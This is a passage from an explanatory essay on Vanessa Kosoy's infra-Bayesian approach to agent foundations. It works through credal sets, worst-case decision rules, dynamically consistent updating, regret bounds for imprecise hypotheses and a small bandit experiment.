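- The agent's privileged viewpoint. AIXI judges how simple a hypothesis is by how briefly it describes the agent's own inputs and outputs, whereas physicists look at the underlying equations.
- A descriptive theory of agents, which would identify the agents in the world and their goals. This is harder than it sounds, because any behaviour at all is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behaviour.

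Non-realizability is only one of three obstacles under the second heading, and Kosoy uses a password terminal to show that removing it would not be enough for good guarantees. An agent types binary digits, gets a reward for the right password, and has to start again after every wrong one. It knows all of this except the password, which has 20 digits. Its hypothesis class contains the true environment, it can undo any mistake, and it is missing only 20 bits of information. But there are 2²⁰ possible passwords, so it will need about half a million attempts on average, or some ten million keystrokes. Ideally, regret would depend on how much the agent has to learn, but this example rules out the natural bound of that kind.

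Kosoy also mentions Demski and Garrabrant's work in the agenda, but when discussing the agent's privileged viewpoint, not non-realizability. She and Appel have a further theory for the problem of the privileged viewpoint, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which is the subject of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). So by her account, the narrow thesis doesn't cover part of what Demski and Garrabrant were looking for.

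Kosoy holds something close to the broad view. In an interview with Will Petillo, she endorsed the hypothesis that learning captures most of what people mean by thinking, and called it the basis of her whole research programme. She starts with AIXI and the theory of reinforcement learning, looks for what is missing, and adds it. She cited recent advances in AI as evidence for the hypothesis. These advances are good evidence that learning can produce thinking, but weaker evidence that learning theory can explain it, because, as she said in the same interview, nobody has a good mathematical theory of why deep learning works.

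The broad thesis also risks being too easy to satisfy. A commenter on the 2018 agenda objected that people avoid nuclear war by thinking, not by trial and error. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she means only that the true environment is unknown at the start, and that she assumes nothing about what goes on inside the agent. The commenter pointed out that this definition is broad enough to include Bayesian reasoning. She agreed, but said that she also wants a guarantee of good performance in particular environments. Their main disagreement was over this guarantee. The commenter would have settled for something like AIXI with a well-chosen prior, and thought evolution might have found such a prior by trying many. Kosoy worried about what she calls Bayesian paranoia, in which an agent whose prior makes it plausible that lifting its left arm will send it to hell never lifts the arm, and so never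 finds out otherwise. The broad thesis therefore does exclude some agents, because being optimal according to one's own prior isn't enough to count as intelligent.

Kosoy's later work has not narrowed the programme. According to a later review, the 2023 agenda is still the best overview of the programme, and there are more open problems than researchers available to work on them. One of Kosoy's more recent posts is a paper with Appel that proves regret bounds for models with convex sets of probabilities. In January 2026 she was inviting people to apply for her mentorship.

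### How Kosoy judges a theory

Kosoy explains her method most clearly when she says why she does not count expected utility among AIXI's problems. Several theorems derive the rule of maximizing expected utility from a few plausible assumptions. Kosoy treats these theorems as evidence and doesn't expect a watertight proof that the rule is right, so she thinks critics who attack the assumptions one by one miss the point. She is more impressed by how much people have built on expected utility, including control theory, game theory and the theory of reinforcement learning. She recommends starting from plausible assumptions, building a theory, and then asking whether it is rich, fits with other knowledge, explains things and proves useful. Even if the attempt fails, one has probably learned something.

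In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy applies the same approach to philosophy. She holds that theorists should prefer simple theories that agree with intuition where intuition is reliable, then try them on new cases. They should expect the first model to be grossly oversimplified and improve it by attacking its assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant treat a puzzle like the five-and-ten problem as a clue to a missing concept, while on Kosoy's approach it is more like a test of a theory built for other reasons.

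Kosoy and Demski discussed this difference in 2019. Kosoy said that Demski was thinking about what happens inside an algorithm, while she was thinking about what the algorithm should achieve. She argued that people can only speculate about how intelligent agents work but should be able to say what an intelligent agent is. Demski answered that he cared about goals for algorithms too, but that she had a fairly fixed notion of regret and wanted agents that did well by it, whereas he was still looking for a notion that captured what he wanted to understand. Kosoy disagreed, saying that she did both and that the notion needs constant refinement. She also credited Garrabrant's logical induction with helping to move her away from pure Bayesianism and towards incomplete hypotheses.

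Still, Kosoy may have changed the question. She told Filan that solving a decision problem means the agent can build a model of it that leads to the right actions. The easiest way to picture this, she said, is to let the agent face the same situation repeatedly and see what it converges to. But Demski and Garrabrant wanted to know what it means for Emmy to choose at all, and she might face her choice only once. Similarly, Shah thought infra-Bayesianism was significant progress but didn't feel it had given him a better philosophical understanding of embedded agency.

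Demski agreed with Kosoy that thinking about repeated versions solves many of these decision problems, but he didn't want a designer to have to put an agent through each problem many times. He thought an agent that has understood the rules of chess should be able to improve by thinking about the game. Kosoy replied that without a training sequence the agent would never discover the rules, and that philosophers who leave this context out may end up with questions that make no sense. Demski wanted enough training for the agent to learn the rules, but not so much that it could learn good play from experience alone. An adequate learning theory would therefore have to account for what an agent works out between experiences.

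Changing a question is fine if the new answer gives people what they wanted from the old one. The two banknotes don't matter in themselves, so an agent that reliably learns to take the ten may be all that anyone needs there. This defense is harder to make for Emmy's choice, because regret bounds already assume that the question has an answer. Kosoy could answer that an assumption is justified by the theory it supports. But standard Bayesian decision theory is also rich, useful and well connected to other fields, and both sides agree that it fails for agents like Emmy. Kosoy's criterion is a good guide to which theories deserve more work, but it can't show that a theory covers the cases Demski and Garrabrant raised.

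## How an agent learns with imprecise hypotheses

Suppose an agent reads an endless string of binary digits and suspects that every digit in an even position is 0. It has no idea what determines the digits in odd positions, which might come from a fair coin, a computation too long for the agent to run, or another agent trying to mislead it. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single probability distribution over whole strings, so it implies a probability for every digit, including those in odd positions. An imprecise hypothesis can fix the digits in even positions and leave the others open. Kosoy, who used this example when talking to Filan, represents the hypothesis as the set of all distributions under which the digits in even positions are certain to be 0. Some of these distributions make the other digits random, and others make them follow a fixed pattern, which may be uncomputable.

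Filan asked why the agent couldn't average over the set, as a Bayesian would. Kosoy answered that the average would again make definite predictions about the odd digits. If the average treats them as tosses of a fair coin, the agent is certain that half of them will be 1 in the long run. If it covers coins of every bias, the agent is certain that the proportion of 1s will converge, but it won't if the digits come in alternating blocks of 0s and 1s, each twice as long as the last.

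This false precision can cost money. Suppose that before each digit the agent may bet on its value, winning $1.10 if it guesses right and losing $1 if it guesses wrong. Under any single distribution, one of the two values has a probability of at least one half, so the agent expects to gain at least five cents from the better guess and always bets. Now suppose a device generates the odd digits by predicting the agent's guess and producing the opposite. The agent wins $1.10 on each even digit and loses $1 on each odd one. Updating doesn't help, because its updated beliefs are still a single distribution. An agent that doesn't assign precise probabilities to the odd digits can decline those bets and keep the $1.10 it wins on each even digit.

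### Credal sets and the worst-case rule

A credal set is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. With only two possible outcomes, one number describes a distribution, so a credal set is an interval. For example, if an urn holds 100 red and black balls and an observer knows only that at most 25 are red, the probability of drawing red is between 0 and 0.25. The observer has Knightian uncertainty within that interval, meaning they assign no probabilities to the values in it.

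"Closed" means that the set includes its end points, so that a lowest expected utility exists. "Convex" means that if the set contains two distributions *P* and *Q*, it also contains every mixture α*P* + (1 − α)*Q*, with α between 0 and 1. Adding these mixtures to a set never changes its lowest expected utility, because the expected utility of a mixture lies between those of *P* and *Q*.

An agent that acts needs a set of environments, each of which combines with a policy to give a distribution over what happens. Let *H* be an imprecise hypothesis of this kind, μ an environment in it, π a policy, and *U* the agent's utility, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The value of the policy under the hypothesis is its lowest expected utility:

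$$V_H(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in H} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U]$$

Under the worst-case rule, the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of *V*, which is different from avoiding the worst possible outcome. If every environment in *H* gives an accident a probability of one in a million, the agent uses that probability, however terrible the accident would be.

### A prior over imprecise hypotheses

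The agent doesn't have to commit itself to one hypothesis. It can also consider that the even digits are all 1, that they alternate, or that each digit has some fixed relation to the next. It gives each hypothesis *Hᵢ* a prior weight *pᵢ* and chooses

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i p_i \, V_{H_i}(\pi)$$

So the agent averages across hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst environment only within each one. A Bayesian agent is the special case in which every hypothesis contains a single environment.

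Kosoy thinks it makes sense to give probabilities to hypotheses even when none of them describes the world completely, because the class probably contains a coarser description that is correct in what it specifies. One could start with detailed hypotheses that take too much computation and replace each with a vaguer version that takes less. Several vague hypotheses can be true at once, so their probabilities need not be the chances of competing alternatives. Kosoy also describes the probabilities as a way to make the agent do well under most of its hypotheses while demanding less of it under complicated ones, which take longer to learn.

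A hypothesis under which every action is equally bad has no effect on the choice. Take the bandit whose levers pay off with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and suppose the agent gives 95 percent to the machine working normally and 5 percent to a hypothesis under which anything could happen, including a meteor strike that leaves it with nothing. The two levers are then worth

$$0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.57 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.475$$

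The agent pulls the better lever, just as it would if it had never considered the meteor. In general, a hypothesis with weight *p*, under which every policy has the same value *c*, adds *pc* to every policy's total and doesn't change their ranking. The same is true of a meteor that would make everything wonderful.

The result changes if the agent can still do something worthwhile before the meteor lands. Suppose that saying goodbye to its friends is worth 0.1 on a normal day and 0.02 on the day of the meteor. With the same probabilities of 95 and 5 percent, saying goodbye has an expected value of only 0.096, so the agent keeps playing. But if the agent puts the normal day and the meteor in one credal set, without probabilities, the lowest value is 0 for the lever and 0.02 for saying goodbye, so it spends every day saying goodbye. A designer therefore has to decide carefully which uncertainties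 to leave without probabilities within a hypothesis and which to express as probabilities between hypotheses.

Regret now has a meaning for an imprecise hypothesis too. It is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best lowest value that any policy could have under that hypothesis:

$$\text{Regret}_H(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} V_H(\pi') - V_H(\pi)$$

The definition of learning stays the same, with this regret in place of the ordinary one. If the true environment belongs to one of the sets, an agent that learns the class ends up with at least the utility that someone who knew that set from the start could have guaranteed. A small average regret over the prior is enough for this. If the average is at most *r*, regret under a hypothesis with prior weight *p* is at most *r*/*p*, because regret is never negative. Kosoy and her colleagues have proved regret bounds for some classes.

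With this definition, the agent only has to assume that the world has some simple, easily computed properties that it can use. It doesn't need the Bayesian's dogmatic belief that the whole world is easy to compute.

### COPY and REVERSE HEADS

Learning also requires a way to revise beliefs, and the obvious way fails. Kosoy and Appel show this with an agent that sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two environments and has Knightian uncertainty about which.

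- In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

The agent has four possible policies. Matching the coin is worth 1 in COPY, but in REVERSE HEADS it is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The other values follow in the same way:

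| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Say the opposite | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. An agent with a private source of randomness could do better by saying "tails" every time the coin lands tails and three quarters of the time it lands heads. This policy is worth 0.625 in both environments. Kosoy and Appel exclude such policies because an embedded agent's random number generator is part of the world, so others might read it or tamper with it.

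Now suppose the coin lands heads, and the agent updates each environment separately and then applies the worst-case rule. Saying "heads" would get it 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" would get it 0 and 1. The lowest value is 0 either way, so the agent is indifferent, although it clearly preferred "tails" before the coin landed.

A small change to the rewards makes the agent prefer to break its plan, rather than being indifferent. Suppose saying "heads" on heads earns a reward of 0.1 in REVERSE HEADS instead of 0. Matching the coin then has a lowest value of 0.3, so the best plan is still to always say "tails", which has a lowest value of 0.5. But once the agent has seen heads and updated each environment separately, "heads" has a lowest value of 0.1 and "tails" has a lowest value of 0, so the agent says "heads" instead of following the plan.

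Updating every distribution separately is a well-established rule called full Bayesian updating. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* lists Fagin and Halpern, Wasserman and Kadane, and Jaffray among those who proposed it between 1990 and 1992, and derives it from axioms about preferences. One drawback is that an agent that starts out completely ignorant may never learn. Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, and the agent's credal set contains every way of dividing probability between the two possibilities. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds on the first possibility by 1,024 in every distribution, but the odds across the set still range from zero to infinity. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer guessing heads, although its best plan before the first toss was to guess whichever side had come up more often.

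*Updating Confidence in Beliefs* (Hill, 2019) offers another way to deal with complete ignorance. The agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up only those it is less confident in.

### Keeping account of the other branch

Kosoy and Appel instead have the agent keep two pieces of information that full Bayesian updating discards. For each environment, the expected utility of a policy splits into a part from the branch the agent has observed and a part from all the others:

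$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}[U] = \underbrace{\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{observed branch}} \mu^{\pi}(x)\,U(x)}_{m(U)} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_{x \,\notin\, \text{observed branch}} \mu^{\pi}(x)\,U(x)}_{b}$$

Here *x* is a complete history and μ^π(*x*) is its probability before the agent observed anything. After updating, the agent stores a pair (*m*, *b*). The measure *m* keeps the original probabilities of histories in the observed branch, without rescaling them to sum to 1. The number *b* is the value that the agent's plan would have earned in the other branches.

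Return to the original example and suppose the agent would have said "tails" on tails. That would have earned it 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and these are the two values of *b*. In both environments *m* gives the observed branch a weight of 0.5. After seeing heads, the agent calculates:

| What it says | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
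| "Tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

It says "tails", as planned, and the two lowest values are the same as those it calculated before the toss. In the modified version, the value of "heads" rises to 0.3, which is still below the value of "tails".

An update rule has this property, called dynamic consistency, if updating on an observation never changes the agent's preference between two policies that differ only in what the agent does after that observation. The pairs guarantee this because *m*(*U*) and *b* always add up to the original expected utility.

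The agent needs *b* as well as *m*. Suppose one environment gave an observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01. Full Bayesian updating discards the fact that the first predicted the observation fifty times better. Storing the unscaled probabilities in *m* preserves this fact, but without *b*, the environment that predicted badly would look like the worst case. If the agent expects a utility of 0.6 everywhere, the observed branch contributes 0.3 in the first environment and only 0.006 in the second. Adding the value from the other branches, which is stored in *b*, brings both totals back to 0.6. The agent's later choices can change the second total by at most 0.01, so they will usually matter much more in the first environment.

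The updated beliefs also depend on the agent's plans and goals. If the agent had planned to say "heads" on tails, the values of *b* would be 0 and 0.25. On heads, the lowest value of saying "heads" would then be 0.25, and the lowest value of saying "tails" would be 0. So what the agent should do on heads depends on what it would have done on tails. A Bayesian can ignore the other branch, because *b* adds the same amount to every option when there is only one distribution.

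For convenience, the agent can rescale the pairs without changing the ranking of the options. It subtracts the smallest *b* from all of them, which leaves 0.25 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. It then divides everything by the gap between the lowest value if all goes perfectly from here on (0.75) and the lowest value if all goes as badly as possible (0.25). The gap is 0.5, so both environments end up with a weight of 1 and COPY has a bonus of 0.5.

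With a single distribution, the gap is the probability of the observation, and the procedure reduces to Bayes' theorem. With a prior over several hypotheses, the agent multiplies each prior weight by that hypothesis's gap and rescales the results to total 1. If the agent sees a 1 in an even position of the digit string, the hypothesis that all even digits are 0 had ruled this out, so *m* and the gap are both zero, and the hypothesis's weight becomes zero. Nothing the agent does can affect its value under a refuted hypothesis, so it discards the hypothesis for the same reason it ignores the unavoidable meteor.

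An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of such pairs, scaled so that a guaranteed utility of 0 has value 0 and a guaranteed utility of 1 has value 1. The formal definition also adds every pair that could never lower a value, so that two sets count as the same if they always give the same values. A credal set is the simplest case, where every *b* is zero and every *m* is an ordinary probability distribution.

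Kosoy prefers an equivalent description, in which an infradistribution is a rule for assigning values to bets. For an ordinary probability distribution, this rule is linear, so two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. For an infradistribution, it only has to be monotone, meaning that a bet that pays more in every case is never worth less, and concave, meaning that a mixture of two bets is worth at least the weighted average of their values. If the probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45, a bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 on tails is worth 0.55. Together they pay 1 for certain, so the pair is worth 1, which is more than the 0.85 obtained by adding their separate values.

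Much of this is older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy told Filan that she had built on imprecise probability, a field that already used convex sets of distributions, though she had only vaguely heard of it when she had the idea. She credits the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler with publishing an equivalent update rule in 1993, though they described beliefs through an agent's preferences among actions and didn't use pairs. Kosoy considers the main new contributions to be the connection to reinforcement learning, with its long sequences of actions and regret bounds, and the consequences for problems about predictors.

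### Why assume the worst?

Rohin Shah saw nothing in the theory that forces an agent to assume the worst. He suspected that assuming the best, with suitable adjustments elsewhere, would give the same results. He added that people's risk aversion, one possible justification for assuming the worst, looks quite different from literal worst-case reasoning.

Kosoy replied that only the worst-case rule provides guarantees. In the coin example, an agent that assumed the best would match the coin, because doing so gets 1 in COPY. But it would get only 0.25 if it was in REVERSE HEADS, so the 1 was not guaranteed. The worst-case agent gets at least 0.5 in both environments. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that, under mild assumptions, almost any guarantee can be expressed as the worst-case rule applied to some hypothesis.

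Another well-known rule is to minimize the largest regret. The best possible values are 1 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so matching the coin and always saying "tails" each have a largest regret of 0.5, and they tie under this rule. Kosoy pointed out that this rule becomes the worst-case rule if hypotheses can depend on the utility function. Here, adding 0.25 to the values in REVERSE HEADS produces the same tie under the worst-case rule.

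This is a good answer for someone who wants guarantees, as Kosoy does. But it doesn't show that a rational agent has to want them, and an agent willing to gamble on COPY has made no mistake in its reasoning.

### Why agree with one's past self?

Other readers questioned dynamic consistency. One reordered the coin example. An agent first learns that it is in one of two worlds, one that rewards "heads" and one that rewards "tails", and picks "heads" because it has no reason to prefer either. A voice then explains that a fair coin had landed heads, and describes the rewards the agent would have been offered if the coin had landed tails. These are the rewards from COPY and REVERSE HEADS, so the agent should now switch to "tails", even though its actual options have not changed. The reply was that switching is defensible if one also thinks an agent should sometimes accept a loss because of what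 would have happened had a coin landed the other way.

Kosoy observed that one could raise the same complaint against Bayes' theorem, since priors are subjective and nothing obviously obliges people to keep their old ones. Her own reason for consistency comes from learning theory. A regret bound measures the performance of a whole policy from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to satisfy the bound should keep to that standpoint. She made an exception for an agent whose earlier self had reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its own, for instance because the later self would have run more computations.

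Her defense shows that consistency is useful for a designer who chooses an agent's policy in advance. It is reasonable to question whether the reward on tails should still count for an agent that has already seen heads and will never face the choice again. The answer depends on whether one evaluates the policy or the single act, and learning theorists evaluate policies.

### Does the agent treat every unknown as an enemy?

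Critics also worry that worst-case reasoning leads to paranoia. One imagined an agent that understands most of physics but not some new particle. If someone processes data about the particle on an insecure computer, the agent might assume that a hostile superintelligence has taken over the machine, and blow up the laboratory. Another critic suggested that the agent would burn energy just to keep a hypothetical enemy from using it.

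Kosoy replied that the agent begins with a prior over many hypotheses, not with complete uncertainty about everything. Some of these hypotheses limit how likely a disaster is, and the agent can learn that they are correct. She said the agent assumes the worst only about what is "not only unknown but unknowable". Appel added that the enemy is a figure of speech for the minimum in a formula.

In the case of the burned energy, the agent's choice depends on its prior. Suppose that burning energy is worth 0.2 whatever happens. Acting normally is worth 1 if the world is ordinary, and 0 under a hypothesis that allows things to go as badly as the available energy permits. If the ordinary hypothesis has weight *p*, acting normally is worth *p*, so the agent burns energy only if *p* is below 0.2. The theory therefore doesn't make agents paranoid, but an agent with a bad enough prior will still burn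 the energy, much as a Bayesian with a bad prior may never lift its left arm.

Shah raised a milder version of the worry. If the odd digits come from another agent that slightly favors 1, a hypothesis that leaves them completely open never gives the learning agent a reason to bet on them, even at good odds. The remedy is to add a second hypothesis under which some of the odd digits are predictable. The agent can then bet occasionally and stop if it keeps losing, so it loses little if the digits are unpredictable and gains a lot if they are predictable.

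The remedy works only if the agent can learn the second hypothesis, and some imprecise hypotheses can't be learned. If a coin has an unknown but fixed bias, the agent can use past flips to predict future ones and soon guesses well. But if the hypothesis allows each flip to have a different unknown bias, past flips tell the agent nothing about future ones, and no strategy helps. Appel described determining which hypotheses an agent can learn as a big unstudied problem.

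## What has been proved and tested about such learners

Appel and Kosoy have since partly answered the question of which imprecise hypotheses an agent can learn. The answer matters for the reduction because Kosoy offers a performance guarantee where Demski and Garrabrant want new foundations, so the reduction is weak if the guarantee is weak.

### What the agent is promised

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, use a very general setting. On each of *T* rounds the agent chooses an action *a*, sees an outcome and gets a reward *r* between 0 and 1. A hypothesis *M* assigns to each action a convex set *M*(*a*) of probability distributions over outcomes. An environment θ is consistent with *M* if the outcome's distribution always belongs to that set. The distribution can change from round to round, and it can depend on everything the agent has done so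 far. The regret of a policy π is again its shortfall from the best guaranteed value, now added up over all the rounds:

$$\text{Reg}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \text{ consistent with } M} \left( T \cdot \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_\mu[r] \; - \; \mathbb{E}_\theta^\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \right)$$

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some algorithm keeps regret below a constant times *T*^*p*, with *p* less than 1, under every hypothesis in the class.

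When several hypotheses are true, the most favourable one sets the standard. If a lever pays a dollar 65 percent of the time, the hypotheses that it pays at least 40 percent of the time and at least 60 percent of the time are both true. An agent that learns a class containing both must average at least 60 cents a round in the long run, but it need not reach 65. If another lever pays a dollar 90 percent of the time and no hypothesis in the class covers this, the agent may never find out.

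These theorems weaken the realizability assumption but do not remove it, because the world must still satisfy at least one hypothesis exactly. A designer can always add a hypothesis that rules nothing out and is therefore certain to be true, but that hypothesis guarantees almost nothing.

### Learning a constraint when the rest is unpredictable

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives the example of a small city. Two roads run from a residential area, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. Each day an algorithm sets the length of the red and green lights at the two crossings to keep drivers' waiting time as short as possible. The residents make a fixed but unknown number of leisure trips on average. How they divide these trips between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights.

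The standard bandit theories don't cover this case. One requires each setting of the lights to have a fixed average result. The other lets results change arbitrarily over time, but with infinitely many settings it requires the result to vary smoothly with the setting. This condition can fail because drivers may abruptly change their habits once a red light exceeds a certain length. An imprecise hypothesis can specify the average number of trips and leave open how they are divided among destinations. In the worst case, everyone drives to the destination with the longer wait, and the algorithm looks for the light setting that makes this case least bad.

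Kosoy's algorithm is a cautious form of optimism:

1. Keep the set of hypotheses that the data have not yet ruled out.
2. Find the one with the highest guaranteed value and take the action that is best under it.
3. Repeat that action until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a large part of the set.
4. Drop the hypotheses that fit the average badly, and start again.

If the agent earns the guaranteed value, it has no regret. If it earns less, the average outcome conflicts with the hypothesis, and the agent drops it. Each cycle removes a fixed fraction of the remaining set's volume, so there cannot be many expensive cycles. Over *N* rounds, leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with *N*, regret is at most of order

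$$\frac{R}{S} \, D_Z^2 \, D_W^{5/6} \, \sqrt{N}$$

Here *D_Z* is the dimension of the space that holds the hypotheses, and *D_W* is the number of independent equations that each hypothesis imposes. *R* and *S* describe the geometry of the class. For example, *S* is small when a credal set meets the edge of the space of possible outcomes at a shallow angle. If a gap separates good actions from bad ones, regret grows only with the logarithm of *N*.

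The proof assumes that each hypothesis constrains only the average outcome, that the constraints are equations, that the equations depend linearly on the unknown parameters, and that the reward is a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. The restriction to equations is the most limiting, because much everyday knowledge takes the form of an inequality, such as "at most 25 of the 100 balls are red". Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses that come ever closer to inequalities and shows that regret then grows at least as fast as *N*^((*D*−3)/(*D*−1)), where *D* is the number of dimensions. This is √*N* with 5 dimensions and *N*^0.9 with 21, so over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the bound rises from 1,000 to about 250,000.

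Kosoy's later paper *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) removes rewards and probabilities to study prediction alone. The learner names a set of outcomes that it considers possible. Its answer is correct if the set contains the actual outcome and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. A learner that always answers "anything could happen" is therefore wrong whenever the true hypothesis rules something out. The paper proves that, given finitely many possible outcomes, every hypothesis class falls into one of three groups: the number of mistakes in *N* predictions stays below a constant, grows like √*N* up to logarithms, or can equal *N*. Ordinary prediction has no counterpart to the √*N* group.

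One of Kosoy's examples shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are many lamps, each of which can be on or off whenever the learner looks, except for one unknown lamp that is always on. If a lamp has been on every time so far, the learner can't tell whether "off" is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. One strategy is to answer "on or off" for the first *m* sightings of a lamp that has never been off, and "on" after that. The learner then makes at most *m* mistakes about the special lamp. Any other lamp can catch it out once, but only after *m* sightings, so this happens at most *N*/*m* times. The total is at most

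$$m + \frac{N}{m}$$

which is smallest when *m* is √*N*. For 10,000 predictions, the learner should wait for 100 sightings and will make no more than 200 mistakes.

This result also assumes that the true constraint is in the class. Kosoy reports that her first attempts to drop the assumption suggest that the classical methods don't carry over.

### Which classes an agent can learn

For the general setting, Appel and Kosoy adapt a quantity that Dylan Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary hypotheses, the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward per round an agent must risk losing under hypotheses that it can't yet distinguish from its current forecast. A parameter ε sets how close to the forecast a hypothesis must be to count as indistinguishable. With imprecise hypotheses, closeness runs in one direction only: a hypothesis is close if it allows what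 the agent forecasts, even if it allows much else besides. The resulting bound is

$$\text{Reg} \;\le\; 2T \cdot \text{dec}(\varepsilon) + \alpha + 2T\delta, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta / T}$$

where β limits the total error of the agent's forecasts, α limits how far they overrate its rewards, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent can forecast well enough, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The upper and lower bounds are some distance apart, but they are close enough to settle which classes are learnable in this sense, provided that good forecasts are available.

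The forecasts come from an imaginary betting market, an idea that Appel and Kosoy took partly from Garrabrant and colleagues' work on logical uncertainty. Every hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market when the forecast falls outside the hypothesis's set. The algorithm chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant. If the forecasts kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor's wealth would eventually exceed that total, which is impossible. For a finite class of |*H*| hypotheses, this limits the total error to ln(2|*H*|/δ).

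One more bettor always bets that rewards will be lower than forecast. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 0.8, and the true hypothesis is only that it gives at least 0.7. Without this bettor, the agent could forecast 0.9 forever, because that forecast is consistent with the hypothesis.

Appel and Kosoy improve earlier regret bounds in two cases. For the linear bandits of Kosoy's thesis, their bound grows in proportion to *D_Z* rather than its square. For tasks with several steps and a finite number of states, they lower the bound over *T* episodes from order *T*^(2/3), proved by Yi Tian and colleagues, to order √*T*. Over a million episodes, this lowers the bound from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring other factors. In these tasks every episode starts afresh, so no mistake can do lasting damage. The new algorithm is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether an efficient one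 can match its bound.

The same bound shows that the difficulty in Kosoy's game with the 20-digit password is getting useful information, not forecasting. If each complete password counts as one action and δ is 1 percent, the limit on total forecasting error is only about 19. But until the agent guesses correctly, each attempt has about a one-in-a-million chance of revealing anything useful. The coefficient therefore stays near 1 until *T* reaches about 19 × 2²⁰, or 20 million rounds. Before that, the bound on regret exceeds the total reward available. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, since the agent can only guess.

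Kosoy would like a theory in which regret depends on how much there is to learn. Such a theory therefore needs a further assumption that excludes worlds like the one just described. It would have to be something like the assumption that an agent can do well without guessing passwords. Assuming that the world contains no passwords wouldn't work, because the real world does contain them.

### Small experiments

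*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a working infra-Bayesian agent for problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. In the first test, the agent had a single probability distribution and no Knightian uncertainty, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary two-armed bandits, as it should.

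In Aryal and colleagues' next test, one lever gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities could change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. In the worst case, the first lever averaged 0.7 and the second 0.4, so the agent got 0.3 less per round than it could have. A Bayesian agent that was sure the first lever was better could fall short by up to 0.5 per round. This is a weak comparison, though, because a Bayesian agent that spread its belief evenly over the allowed range would also pull the second lever, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge.

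In a harder test, the agents had to learn which of two levers gave a reward more often. One gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 lever also had a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The Bayesian agents started with a probability that the world was risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had Knightian uncertainty about whether it was risky, but used ordinary probabilities for which lever gave a reward more often. Some Bayesian agents were greedy and always took the action with the highest expected value. Others used Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true.

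| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
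| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Where most worlds were safe, its caution raised its median regret to about a hundred times that of the greedy Bayesian.

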